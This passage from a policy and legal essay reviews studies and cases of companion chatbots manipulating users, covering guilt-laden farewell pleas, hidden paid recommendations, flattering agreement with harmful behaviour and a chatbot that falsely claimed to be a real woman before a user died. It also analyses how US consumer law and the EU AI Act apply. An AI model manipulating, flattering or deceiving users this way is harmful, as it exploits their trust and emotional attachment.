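*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a much larger Google DeepMind study of 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, reports partly similar results. Gemini 3 Pro argued for one side of a choice, while a comparison group read cards that were also slanted, so the comparison isolates what conversation adds to one-sided information. Conversation had a considerable effect in the investment task. More people reversed their allocation after talking to the model, and more staked a small bonus on the strategy they had chosen. With food supplements, the model changed some preferences when instructed to use manipulative tactics, but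 it did not lead more people to give up bonus money for a trial pack. Results in India differed from those in the other two countries on nearly every measure, so a finding from one market may not hold in another.

In the conversations about public policy, explicit instructions to manipulate raised the share of replies containing appeals to guilt, fear and the like from 9% to 30%, but did not persuade more people. Such tactics did help in some of the investment and supplement comparisons. Still, both experiments suggest that the goal a company gives its model matters at least as much as the wording, and that a regulator who looks only for appeals to guilt would miss much of the influence.

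### Following a chatbot's advice

People take personal advice from chatbots even when nobody is trying to sell them anything. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports an experiment in which 2,302 British adults talked to GPT-4o for twenty minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the model's advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group.

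Participants were not noticeably more careful when the stakes were higher. They reported following more than 60% of the advice that an automated grader had rated as high-stakes, and 62% of those with the most severe problems said they had acted on the model's advice. These figures are self-reported, and some participants may have wanted to please the researchers. The hobby group's 59.5% also shows how readily people say yes to this question.

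Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than those who had talked about hobbies, but by the follow-up there was no difference. People who followed the advice about their problem reported higher wellbeing than those who ignored it, but the same was true of tips about hobbies. Perhaps people who are ready to change something tend both to follow advice and to feel better.

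The study found little sign of harm either, but the researchers ran a filter that replaced harmful replies before anyone saw them. Without it, about 1% of participants would have received at least one potentially harmful message. A typical companion user has no research team filtering replies, and has many more conversations.

Agreeable advice is a more ordinary risk. In research by Myra Cheng and colleagues, published in *Science* and covered in HealthDay's *Want A Bootlicking Yes Man?* (2026), chatbots tended to side with users who described harmful or even illegal behaviour. Somebody who complains about a sister may therefore get agreement where a friend would have asked for the sister's side. In an exploratory analysis, Luettgau and colleagues found that people followed advice more often when the model had flattered them more.

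Some results are more favourable. *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025) found that people who had short chats with a bot about emotional topics felt happier at that moment than people who wrote about the same topics alone. This is consistent with the British trial if the increase in happiness is real but brief. *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025), a Behavioural Insights Team experiment with 3,793 adults, found that AI advice helped people avoid some well-known errors of judgement, such as spending more on a failing project because they had already spent money on it. Whether it helped depended on the error and on how the advice was presented.

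Advice can also influence people in ways that are hard to call good or bad. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Soh and colleagues in which people reflected on their careers, either with a GPT-4o agent or by answering written questions alone. Those who used the agent ended up less committed to their career plans. Some of them may have come to a useful doubt while others simply lost confidence, and the provider had no stake in either outcome.

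### Four weeks with a friendlier model

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), from Oxford and the same government institute, studied how a model's friendliness affects users in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They adjusted the internal activity of Llama 3.1, an open model, to turn its relationship-seeking behaviour up or down by measured amounts. The warmest versions joked, claimed to have feelings and showed interest in the user, while the coldest were formal and distant. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation.

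People who used the warm versions reported more sadness when conversations ended (6 points more on a 100-point scale), a stronger wish for AI companionship in future (6 points), more reliance on the model (3 points) and more comfort in sharing personal information (2.5 points). Participants found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. After a month, the warm versions had not measurably improved people's emotional or social health.

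So attachment and enjoyment diverged. For 23% of participants across all versions, sadness at parting rose while liking fell, which Kirk and colleagues regard as an early signal of dependency. They estimate that warm models produce one additional case for every 23 people, or for every 11 if the conversations are also emotional. The pattern is a statistical profile, not a diagnosis, and the average effects are small. But moderately warm models produced the strongest attachment, not the warmest ones, and the typical model released in 2025 was already fairly close to that level of warmth.

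Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, followed 992 people who got relationship advice from a chatbot for five days. Participants became more willing to take its advice from day to day. By the end, people in two of the three groups were also less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances or experts for advice. It would be worrying if a companion had this effect. However, every group used a chatbot, so the drop in comfort might have come from something else, such as spending five days thinking about strained relationships.

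The third group's comfort with friends and experts held steady. Its chatbot had a profile of each user from a questionnaire, while the chatbots in the other groups either remembered earlier conversations or had no information about the user. Personal information otherwise had less effect than one might expect. People did not feel closer to the chatbot when it remembered past chats, and advice uptake was initially lower with both personalised versions than with the plain one. In the British advice trial, giving GPT-4o personal details raised reported follow-through only from 73.6% to 77.7%. Personal details confided over months could have a stronger effect than those from a questionnaire or four previous chats, but these trials were too short to tell.

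### Advertising inside assistants and companions

Advertising gives a company reasons to use this influence beyond selling extra minutes. *Who profits when AI earns your trust?* (Goutbeek, 2026), a paper for the European Policy Centre, describes three. Intimate disclosures make advertising easier to target, so the company gains when users confide more. Emotional attachment keeps users from switching to a rival, even if the service gets worse. The ability to shift people's preferences is also worth money to advertisers.

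Goutbeek overstates the benefit of subscriptions in thinking that they broadly align the company's interests with the user's. Replika sells subscriptions and still sent departing users pleas to stay. A companion could also send message 4 without any advertiser being involved. Advertising adds to the commercial pressure on a companion, but banning it would leave much of that pressure in place.

ChatGPT is the largest test of this so far. In 2024 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the combination of advertising and AI "uniquely unsettling" (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *OpenAI’s New Business Model*, 2026). OpenAI announced its first advertising test on 16 January 2026 and began showing advertisements in February. It expanded them to 31 European countries in August (Kitson, *ChatGPT ads are being rolled out to 31 European countries*, 2026). OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads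 expands to 26 new countries* reports that by 21 October more than 100,000 advertisers had used the system and it covered 89 countries, while The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* puts the number of countries at 83.

OpenAI's stated rules limit ChatGPT advertisements to logged-in adults on the free plan and on Go, the cheapest paid plan. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads To India* (2026) reports that the company promises to label the advertisements and keep them separate from the chatbot's answers, and says that advertisers cannot see chats or personal data. OpenAI has also promised to keep advertisements away from sensitive or regulated topics. How well this protects companion users depends largely on whether OpenAI counts a conversation about loneliness as sensitive. Barring advertisers from reading chats also does not stop OpenAI from using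 those chats to choose which advertisements to show.

Character.AI, a dedicated companion, carries advertising, while Anthropic has advertised its assistant, Claude, as a product that will stay ad-free. When Goutbeek wrote in April, no major provider was putting paid content into the answers themselves. But this restraint depends on the companies' own promises, and Goutbeek argues that such promises tend to weaken under financial pressure. That pressure is considerable, since OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put advertising income at a rate of $1 billion a year after less than 200 days.

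OpenAI defends advertising by saying that it helps pay for free access for more than a billion people a week. This is a serious point for companion users, many of whom could not or would not pay. Goutbeek, who wants to restrict advertising on AI products that people use for emotional support, replies that support with a proven medical benefit belongs in the health system, and that people lose little by going without support that doesn't work. This reply overlooks people who want company rather than treatment, and who can value an evening chat as they value television, even if it improves no clinical score.

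Few users seem to welcome the trade. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) reports a small survey of 48 people, in which 65% called advertisements in chatbot answers unacceptable and 4% called them acceptable. Some worried that they would trust the chatbot and miss a hidden advertisement, as most participants in the bookshop experiment did.

### One warm tone, three messages

A companion might write, "You told me how much those long talks mean to you. Don't let them slip away." The next line could be a link to a paid plan or a suggestion to ring the user's sister. Both versions use the same thing the user confided and the same affection. A warm tone may well make both more effective, since people relied more on the friendlier models in the four-week trial. A rule about tone would therefore have to allow both or forbid both. The two differ in who gets paid, what the user knows,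 what happens to the things they confided, and what they lose by saying no.

Message 6, "Why not call your sister tonight?", does well on all of these. Nobody earns anything from the call, nothing about the suggestion is hidden, and the user loses nothing by ignoring it. The message uses what the user said about the sister for the purpose the user probably had in mind. It also encourages the user to leave the app and talk to the kind of person that participants in the five-day study had become less comfortable asking for advice. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) tested Sunnie, a wellbeing chatbot designed partly to encourage contact with other people, over six weeks with US college students. Sunnie also gives badges and rewards streaks of regular use, features that critics count as dark patterns in Replika.

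Even message 6 would become a form of message 5 if the companion suggested a counsellor instead of a sister and the counselling platform paid a fee for each new client. The advice might still be good, but the user would have no way to know whether the companion would have given it without the fee.

Message 5 fails on payment and on disclosure, and disclosure is easier to fix. A companion could add "The maker of this tea pays us" and keep recommending the tea just as warmly. In the bookshop experiment, more than half of the participants still chose a sponsored book when the chatbot's persuasion was labelled. Taking the product out of the conversation seems to protect people better. When the chatbot listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally, 26.8% chose one, not far above chance. OpenAI's rule that advertisements must stay separate from answers should work in a similar way,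 and it probably matters more than the label. But a separate advertisement can still draw on what someone has confided. Somebody who mentions insomnia to a companion at two in the morning is looking for comfort, and an advertisement for tea beside the reply uses the remark for a purpose they did not choose.

Message 4, the plea to subscribe to keep shared memories, is open about the payment, but a user who refuses loses those memories, which may be painful. In the four-week trial, sadness at parting rose mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access to the model, even though the warm versions had become less engaging. Someone might therefore pay to keep a companion they enjoy less than they used to, so the payment would not prove that the service is good for them. Kirk and colleagues did not charge participants, so we don't know how many people would pay. The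 plea would be much closer to an ordinary sale if users could download their conversations for free and take them elsewhere, and if the company described what the paid plan stores without mentioning the companion's feelings.

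## United States consumer protection law and companion apps

Congress has passed no law specifically for companion AI, and the main bills before it concern minors. At the national level, the six messages therefore fall under Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, an old and very general law that prohibits unfair or deceptive acts or practices in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the government's consumer protection agency, enforces it. Protzmann, in *AI Chatbot Companions*, notes that chatbot companies may already face action under such laws for deceptive design. Several states have also passed companion AI laws.

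### The tests for deception and unfairness

To prove deception, the FTC must show that a company's claim, omission or practice was likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably. It must also be material, meaning likely to affect what people do or decide about a product or service. Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* quotes much the same test. An app that advertises a cure for depression without any evidence easily meets this test, because people choose the app for the promised cure.

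The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone, which helps in chatbot cases because it is possible that no employee wrote the misleading sentence. Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement on deception, a claim can be deceptive even if it misleads only a significant minority of reasonable consumers. If a company aims its product at a particular group, such as people who are ill, the FTC considers how an ordinary member of that group would understand the claim.

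A practice can be legally unfair without involving any falsehood. The FTC must prove that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. In a 1980 policy statement, the FTC explained that substantial injury usually means lost money or a risk to health or safety. A small harm to many people can count, but emotional impact ordinarily does not. When assessing avoidability, courts consider whether people had a free and informed choice.

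This test is narrow partly because the FTC once overreached. In 1978 it proposed limits on television advertisements for sugary foods during children's programmes. The Washington Post's editorial board mocked the idea of a "great national nanny", and Congress curbed the agency's powers, as Techdirt's *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns* (2026) recalls. The FTC issued its 1980 statement under that pressure, and in 1994 Congress wrote the three conditions into the statute. If the FTC tried to stop companion apps from pleading with adults, critics would probably call it a nanny again.

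The available penalties also affect which cases the FTC brings. A company that breaks Section 5 for the first time normally pays no fine, and in 2021 the Supreme Court ended the FTC's quickest way to obtain refunds. Unless the company agrees to pay or has also broken a more specific law, the usual result is an order to stop, with fines if the company disobeys it.

### Fortnite, Amazon Prime and the cancellation rule

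*Bringing Dark Patterns to Light*, a September 2022 report by FTC staff, describes designs that create false beliefs, hide or delay important information, lead to charges people did not authorise, or undermine privacy choices. Its examples include "confirm shaming", in which the wording of a choice makes people feel guilty for saying no. This is the report's closest match to message 3, the plea of loneliness. But a staff report is not law, and the two largest cases that followed were about money.

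In December 2022 Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, agreed to pay $245 million in refunds. The FTC alleged that confusing buttons had led players to buy items with a single press, for instance while trying to wake the game from sleep mode. Epic had received more than a million complaints about unwanted charges. It also locked the accounts of customers who disputed charges with their card company, which cut them off from everything they had bought. The FTC treated both the charges and the lockouts as unfair. Epic paid another $275 million in a separate case over children's privacy, which is why reports often give a total of $520 million.

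The Amazon case relied mainly on the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act (ROSCA), a 2010 law on internet subscriptions that renew until the customer cancels. A seller must disclose the terms clearly before taking payment details, get the customer's express informed consent before charging, and provide a simple way to stop the charges. Sellers who break ROSCA can be fined as well as made to refund customers, which makes it a much stronger enforcement tool than Section 5 alone.

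In 2023 the FTC accused Amazon of signing people up for Prime without proper consent and making it hard to leave. Customers who wanted to cancel had to get through four pages, six clicks and fifteen options, a process Amazon staff called "Iliad", after Homer's epic. In September 2025, days into the trial, Amazon settled for $2.5 billion without admitting wrongdoing. It agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds to an estimated 35 million customers. Amazon also had to give customers a clear button for declining Prime, and could no longer use one reading "No, I don't want Free Shipping." The FTC can therefore act against loaded wording when customers are making a decision about money.

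The FTC had meanwhile written a general rule, the 2024 "click to cancel" rule, which would have required sellers to make cancelling as easy as signing up. The Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck it down in July 2025, six days before it was due to take effect, according to Inside Privacy's *Eighth Circuit Vacates FTC Negative Option Rule*. The court ruled against the FTC for skipping a preliminary economic analysis, which the law requires for rules with an annual effect of $100 million or more, and did not reject the idea itself.

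The ruling restored the 1973 version of the rule. That version covers only "prenotification plans", such as book clubs that announce each month's title and send it unless the member declines, according to Kelley Drye's *FTC Relaunches Negative Option Rulemaking with New Questions, New Branding*. The FTC restarted the rulemaking on 11 March 2026 and took comments until 13 April, according to Gibson Dunn's *FTC Restarts Negative Option Rulemaking After Eighth Circuit Vacatur* (2026). The notice contained no draft text, and the FTC asked whether a new rule was necessary, as Regulatory Oversight reported.

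In the meantime, ROSCA applies to companion subscriptions, and the FTC still uses it. On 2 October 2026, the agency and two states sued a contact lens retailer, partly for allegedly failing to properly disclose how to cancel automatic refills, as the law firm Wiley reports in *Wiley Consumer Protection Download (October 13, 2026)*.

An older case about fake messages is closer to how companions work. In its *NGL Complaint* (2024), the FTC accused an anonymous messaging app of sending users computer-generated messages that seemed to come from people they knew. The app then sold a subscription that promised to reveal the sender. NGL settled for $5 million. The FTC later sued the company behind Sendit, a similar app, alleging that its chief executive knew of complaints about "fake messages and unfair purchases" (the FTC's wording).

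NGL's messages appealed to curiosity, much as message 2 does. But NGL lied about who had written them and charged people to find out, whereas a companion app's user normally knows that the messages come from software and can find out what the "something I want to tell you" is for free.

### Complaints and inquiries about companions

In January 2025 three advocacy groups, the Tech Justice Law Project, the Young People's Alliance and Encode, asked the FTC to investigate Luka, the company behind Replika. Much of their complaint concerns advertising. According to Tech Justice Law Project's *TJLP, Young People’s Alliance, and Encode File FTC Complaint* (2025), Luka promised therapeutic benefits without clinical evidence, misstated research and invented testimonials, using real people's social media handles to make them look genuine. The groups also objected to Luka's claims that Replika could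 teach languages and coach people about money. If the FTC can prove these allegations, Luka's conduct would count as ordinary deception for any product, not just a companion app.

The rest of the complaint concerns the product itself. The groups argue that Replika's human-like design deceives users by leading them into unhealthy attachments. They also describe sales tactics that Chow (2025) reports in more detail in *AI Companion App Replika Faces FTC Complaint*. Bots send the blurred "romantic" pictures that only paying users can open, and they allegedly suggest upgrading during emotionally or sexually charged moments. Replika did not respond to Chow's requests for comment.

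The argument about attachment is much harder to fit into Section 5 of the FTC Act than the argument about advertising, because a user can know that Replika is software and still become attached to it. The argument about sales prompts falls between the two. The prompts lead to a purchase, so any loss is easy to measure, but an offer with a clear price is not deceptive just because it comes at an emotional moment.

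The FTC has announced no action against Luka, but it usually keeps investigations confidential, so it may have opened one. *Stealing Hearts, and Data* (Browning, 2026) reports that Italy's data protection authority fined Luka €5 million in May 2025 for privacy failings and missing age checks.

Other groups have since complained about other providers. The Consumer Federation of America's *In re Unlicensed Practice of Medicine and Mental Health Provider Impersonation* (2025), which 21 other organisations signed, concerns chatbot characters that present themselves as licensed therapists and promise confidentiality. In March 2026, Truth in Advertising (2026) wrote to the head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau about Shapes, a platform that offers chatbot companions.

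The FTC's own inquiry began in September 2025, when it ordered Alphabet, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap, xAI and the parent company of Character.AI, but not Luka, to supply information about their companion products. The commissioners voted 3–0 for the orders. The FTC's announcement (2025) describes a study focused on children and teenagers, without a specific law enforcement purpose, but the questions go well beyond minors. In its cover letter (2025), the FTC asks companies how they "monetize user engagement", how they generate replies, and how they test for negative effects before and after release. The answers could show whether companies choose farewell messages for their effect on session length.

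The public may never learn which companies do so, because the FTC has promised to report confidential commercial information only in aggregate or anonymously. The FTC does not seem to have published a report on the answers yet. Its similar study of social media and video streaming companies took almost four years, from December 2020 to September 2024.

The FTC's 2026 subpoenas belong to a separate investigation that could lead to charges. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026) and ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reported the investigation at the end of September. In mid-October, the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October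 2026). The agency reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies.

None of this coverage suggests that the FTC is looking at emotional appeals. The request for privacy policies is the part most relevant to companion users. A company's promise to keep chats private or not to use them for advertising is a factual claim, and breaking it can be deceptive.

### The six messages under Section 5

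| | Message | Deceptive? | Unfair? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Break reminder | No, if the buttons are as honest as the words | No |
| 2 | Withheld announcement | Only if there is nothing to tell | Hard to prove, because the cost is time |
| 3 | Plea of loneliness | Possibly, if enough users take it literally | Hard to prove, because the cost is time and the user can leave |
| 4 | Plea to subscribe to keep memories | Yes, if the company misstates the terms or what happens to the memories | Possibly, if users had good reason to expect to keep them |
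| 5 | Secretly paid recommendation | Yes | Possibly, but the FTC would hardly need to argue it |
| 6 | "Why not call your sister tonight?" | No | No |

Message 5, the secretly paid recommendation, is the easiest case. Failing to disclose the seller's payment is a material omission because people give more weight to a friend's suggestion than to an advertisement, and the FTC has long required people who endorse products to disclose such payments. The company can fix this by disclosing the payment clearly. But labels made little difference in the bookshop experiment, so a company could comply with the law and keep most of its influence on users.

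A policy that the FTC proposed in July 2026 would support this reading of message 5. In its *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the FTC is mainly concerned with political bias and with state laws, such as Colorado's, that might encourage it. But it also argues more broadly that companies that steer a model "toward unexpected objectives" (as quoted by Reed Smith) are likely to deceive users unless they disclose it. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy and Output* likewise describes the policy as aimed at undisclosed "ideological or other objectives", a description that fits a hidden sales target well.

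A target for session length might also fit, which would bring in messages 2 and 3. But the draft is based on people's expectation of accurate and truthful answers, and "I will be lonely" doesn't really answer a question. Companies may also be able to avoid deception by describing their models' aims truthfully. The public had until 31 July to comment, and the agency did not say whether or when it would issue a final version, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Seeks Comments On Alleged Political Bias in AI Chatbots* (2026).

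Whether Message 4 is legal depends on facts about the business. If the user already gets the memories free and the companion claims that they will disappear, the claim is false and obviously material. If the plan renews automatically and the companion doesn't make that clear before taking payment details, the company breaks ROSCA. An honest plea is harder to challenge. The FTC could compare it to Epic's locked accounts, or to an example in its 1980 statement of a seller who takes apart a home appliance for "inspection" and won't reassemble it until the owner signs a service contract. The comparison is strongest where a company let people build up months of shared history for free and only then announced a price. If the company had explained the limit on the first day, users could have avoided the loss by saving what they cared about.

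The legal result can also depend on where a plea appears. If a user tries to cancel a paid plan and the companion shows three screens of "Please don't leave me" before the final button, the FTC could argue under ROSCA that this is not a simple way to stop the charges, as it did with Amazon's "Iliad" cancellation process. It wouldn't have to prove that anyone felt guilty. ROSCA doesn't cover the same words when the user is only going to bed, because no charge is at stake.

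Message 2, the withheld announcement, implies that the companion has something to say, which is a factual claim of a sort. A company might be deceiving users if its companion routinely sent this message with nothing to follow, since the message affects whether they keep using the service. But a language model can always produce something once the user stays, even if there was nothing to announce when it sent the message. An FTC lawyer would then have to argue about whether the content that followed was worth hearing.

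Message 3 makes a different kind of factual claim, that the AI has a feeling, and the FTC could call that claim unsupported. The company would reply that its users know they are talking to software and read the line as fiction. This reply is strong but perhaps incomplete. The 36% of companion users who agreed that AI cares about their well-being don't necessarily believe that it feels lonely, but a survey that asked about loneliness directly might find that a significant minority do, which would be enough under the 1983 statement.

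A chatbot's claim to be human is more believable from some characters than from others. Phillips, in *The Ticker Tape*, asked chatbots in November 2026 whether they were human. A Character.AI version of Oscar Wilde replied that it was "quite human", which is unlikely to mislead many adults because Wilde died in 1900. Browning describes a much worse case, in which a Meta chatbot called "Big sis Billie" repeatedly assured Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man with cognitive problems after a stroke, that it was real, and gave him an address in New York. He fell on the way there and died. A chatbot's false claim to be a real young woman waiting at an address could also mislead healthy people, and Section 5 is well suited to such claims.

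However, a company can avoid a deception case over message 3 by slightly rewording it. "Please stay a bit longer" contains no claim about feelings, so it cannot be false. In the farewell experiments, "You're leaving already?" added about as much time as the explicit plea did. To stop such a plea, the FTC would have to prove that it is unfair.

### Can an honest plea be unfair?

In the first farewell experiment, the plea not to leave kept people for an extra 26 seconds on average, which a court would probably not call a substantial injury. Users could also have avoided the delay by closing the app with one tap. The 1980 statement almost entirely rules out counting the guilt they felt as an injury. Sleep lost over months, neglected friends or emotional dependency would be more serious, but nobody has shown that farewell pleas cause them. In a Stanford report on AI companions, Hancock, Yang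 and colleagues (2026) say the technology is moving faster than the research on it.

The best argument on the other side is about scale. If each of the 12 million people who used Character.AI in a month lost 26 seconds once, they would lose about 87,000 hours in total. The FTC has long accepted that a small harm to many people can add up to a substantial one. In *FTC v. Neovi* (2010), a case about a service that fraudsters used to write bad cheques, a federal appeals court counted the time and trouble of getting money back as part of the injury. But those people had also lost money, and a court might treat an hour on the phone to a bank differently from a little extra time on an app in the evening. The FTC would have a stronger case if it showed that pleas lead attached users to renew subscriptions they had meant to drop, because it could then measure the harm in dollars.

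On avoidability, the FTC could argue that a button does not give people a free and informed choice, because the user doesn't know that the company may have picked this reply to keep people talking. The 1980 statement supports this argument. In it, the FTC described its purpose as stopping sellers who create or exploit obstacles to free consumer decisions, and gave undue influence over highly susceptible buyers as an example. Someone who has confided in a companion every night since a divorce might be such a buyer. But the experiments also help the company, because the participants knew they were talking to software and could leave at any time.

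Weighing harms against benefits is the easiest part for the FTC. It would consider the benefits of the plea alone, and the experiments gave no sign that people stayed because they were enjoying themselves. The FTC could also point to Flourish, a companion that doesn't use such pleas. The company could answer that some adults deliberately choose a clingy character. This would justify the plea for those users, but not as a default for everyone.

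The FTC's argument would be strongest against a company whose own records show that it identified its most attached users, tested pleas on them, and kept the pleas that lengthened sessions or prevented cancellations. Those records would be evidence of both injury and an obstacle to free choice. Without them, the FTC would have little evidence beyond chat transcripts and session lengths.

The current FTC is also unlikely to bring the case. Andrew Ferguson, now its chairman, wrote in 2024 that regulators "should avoid creating categories of permitted and prohibited emotional responses", as Chow reports. He was writing about targeted advertisements, but the statement applies just as easily to farewell pleas. Ferguson also dissented in 2024 when the FTC accused Rytr, an AI writing tool, of unfairness because customers could use it to mass-produce fake reviews. The agency settled that case (*Rytr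 LLC; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment*, 2024) but set the order aside in December 2025 under Ferguson's leadership. A future commission could take a different view of both matters, but it would still need the evidence of injury, and the company would almost certainly raise a free-speech defence.

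## The European Union's ban on manipulative AI

US law has no general rule against manipulation, so the FTC can act against a companion's pleas only if they count as deceptive or unfair. The European Union has such a rule for AI in Article 5 of its 2024 AI Act, which prohibits harmful manipulation among other practices. The ban covers general assistants such as ChatGPT as well as companion apps, and foreign companies that offer their products in the EU must obey it. To enforce it, however, an authority must also prove that the manipulation has caused significant harm or is likely to, which narrows the ban considerably.

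### The elements of the ban

Article 5(1)(a) prohibits companies from marketing or using an AI system if all of the following are true:

1. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. The techniques have the objective or the effect of materially distorting a person's behaviour.
3. They do this by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision".
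4. The person therefore takes a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
5. This causes significant harm to that person or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) give the most detailed explanation of these terms. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

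Subliminal techniques, such as flashing an image too quickly for people to notice, work below the level of awareness. They matter little in text chats. Manipulative techniques typically exploit biases, psychological weaknesses or a person's situation, while deceptive ones present false or misleading information. The ban can cover a technique that people notice if they cannot control or resist its effect, so it could apply to an open plea such as message 3.

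The European Commission reads the word "purposefully" in the ban broadly. In its view, the ban can cover a system that learned to manipulate from its training data, or that learned to win high ratings from users by manipulating them, even if no human intended this. A company could therefore not defend itself just by showing that no employee wrote the message. But the Commission excuses manipulation that is "merely incidental" if the provider has taken suitable precautions. A court might also read "purposefully" more literally, as requiring that somebody meant to manipulate.

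Either an objective or an effect satisfies the second element. The Commission gives the example of a wellbeing chatbot that leads some users to exercise without rest or water. The ban would apply if those users were likely to suffer harm as serious as a heart attack, even though the provider wanted to make them healthier.

The ban applies only when an AI system substantially distorts a person's behaviour. To make an informed decision, a person needs to understand the options, their risks and benefits, and how the system may be affecting their behaviour. Few users of companion AI could understand that effect, since they don't know whether the company chose a farewell message to lengthen sessions. Authorities normally consider how an average member of the targeted group would react. The European Commission lets them consider a particular individual instead when a system closely tailors its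 messages, which makes this approach suitable for companion AI.

Significant harm can be physical, psychological or financial. Authorities weigh how severe it is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, and whether the damage lasts or accumulates. Brief and reversible effects usually do not count as significant harm unless they happen often. A provider is not responsible for harm that comes from outside events it could not foresee, such as depression caused by something in the user's private life. Many people turn to a companion AI at such times, so companies could raise this defence often.

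### Two companion apps in the guidelines

The European Commission says a companion app could break the law if it imitates human speech and emotion and uses emotional cues that make users dependent on it, with possible consequences such as suicidal behaviour. In the Commission's view, an app can lawfully have a human-like design and respond to emotions, which makes it more appealing and keeps users more engaged, as long as it does not manipulate people in ways likely to cause serious harm, unhealthy attachment or dependency.

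The two examples have almost the same design and differ mainly in what happens to the users. A company therefore cannot tell from the design alone whether its product is legal, and would have to monitor how users fare. The Commission also does not specify how much dependency is too much, or whether the ban applies to dependency without a further harm such as a suicide risk. The warm models in the four-week British trial fall somewhere between the two examples. They made people slightly more reliant and sadder at parting, but the trial did not show the kind of severe harm the Commission describes.

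The ban does not cover lawful persuasion, which may appeal to emotions as well as reason but is open about its aims, gives accurate information and lets people judge for themselves. Manipulation is usually covert and tends to benefit the manipulator at the other person's expense. Advertising is not manipulative in itself, even when AI personalises it. But the European Commission does consider a system manipulative if it secretly reads people's emotions to offer them more expensive products when they are most likely to buy. Replika's alleged upgrade prompts during emotionally charged chats would fit this description if they worked in this way.

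Consent can also make a suspicious technique lawful. The Commission would allow a language course to use subliminal methods if its users knew about them and freely agreed. By the same reasoning, a company could defend a possessive companion character on the grounds that an adult user had deliberately chosen it.

### Age, disability and poverty, but not loneliness

A separate rule, Article 5(1)(b), prohibits AI systems from exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation". An authority must still prove distorted behaviour and significant harm, but not that the system impaired the person's ability to make an informed decision, because the rule treats people in these groups as already less able to protect themselves. One of the European Commission's examples is a therapeutic chatbot that gets people with mental disabilities to buy expensive medical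 products.

The Commission does not treat loneliness as a "specific social or economic situation" under Article 5(1)(b), because anyone can be lonely. Exploiting loneliness may still break the general ban in Article 5(1)(a). Unemployment and heavy debt can qualify, even when temporary. Article 5(1)(b) might therefore cover a companion that pressures a user who has just lost a job, but it would not cover the same pressure on a user who has just lost a spouse.

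In practice the categories overlap. Long-term depression could count as a disability, and many depressed people are also lonely. Old age counts only if the system exploits a weakness that comes from age, but the Commission does mention that sellers might exploit the isolation of many older people.

### The withheld announcement and the two pleas

| Element | Message 2: "Before you go..." | Message 3: "I will be lonely if you leave" | Message 4: Plea to subscribe to keep memories |
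|---|---|---|---|
| Technique | Probably manipulative, since it exploits curiosity | Manipulative, and deceptive if users believe the feeling is real | Manipulative if it exploits attachment, and deceptive if the memories are safe anyway |
| Distorted behaviour | Some: about 80 extra seconds in the experiment | Little: about 26 extra seconds | Unknown |
| Impaired ability to decide | Doubtful | Doubtful, but more plausible for attached users | Probably not, if the terms are honest |
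| Decision not otherwise taken | Staying | Staying | Paying |
| Significant harm | No | Not from one message, possibly over months | Only if the user spends a lot |
| **Would probably fail on** | **Harm** | **Harm** | **Ability to decide, or harm if the plea is false** |

Message 2 had the largest effect in the farewell experiments, but it is the easiest of the three to defend. If a companion sent it every evening for a year and it worked equally well each time, the user would lose about eight hours. The Commission does consider frequency, but losing eight hours over a year is much less serious than the harms it gives as examples, which include suicide, serious illness and the loss of savings.

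For message 3, an authority would do better to challenge the whole product than a single plea. It could argue that months of such messages make users dependent, as in the Commission's first companion example. It would then need evidence that the pleas contribute to the dependency and that serious harm is likely to follow, though the harm need not have happened yet. The farewell experiments were too short to supply that evidence. A good long-term study could therefore change the outcome under the existing law.

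Message 4 resembles another example from the guidelines, a chatbot designed to use advertisements that exploit users' emotional dependency and push them into very harmful purchases. But an honest version of the message includes the price and what users will lose, so the company would say that users can make an informed decision. The authority could reply that attached users understand the offer and still can't resist it, but this would be hard to prove for a plan that costs a few euros a month.

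If the memories would survive anyway, the plea is false and the user's decision is not informed. The case would then depend on how much the user spent. A monthly fee is unlikely to count as significant harm, but some people spend far more. Figueroa (2026), a legal paper on artificial companionship, mentions a married man who spent $10,000 in an app on a virtual girlfriend.

The other three messages are easier to judge. The break reminder and the suggestion to call a sister are lawful. The secretly paid recommendation in message 5 is deceptive, but recommending a packet of tea does not cause significant harm, though recommending a ruinous loan in the same way might.

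### Fines and enforcement

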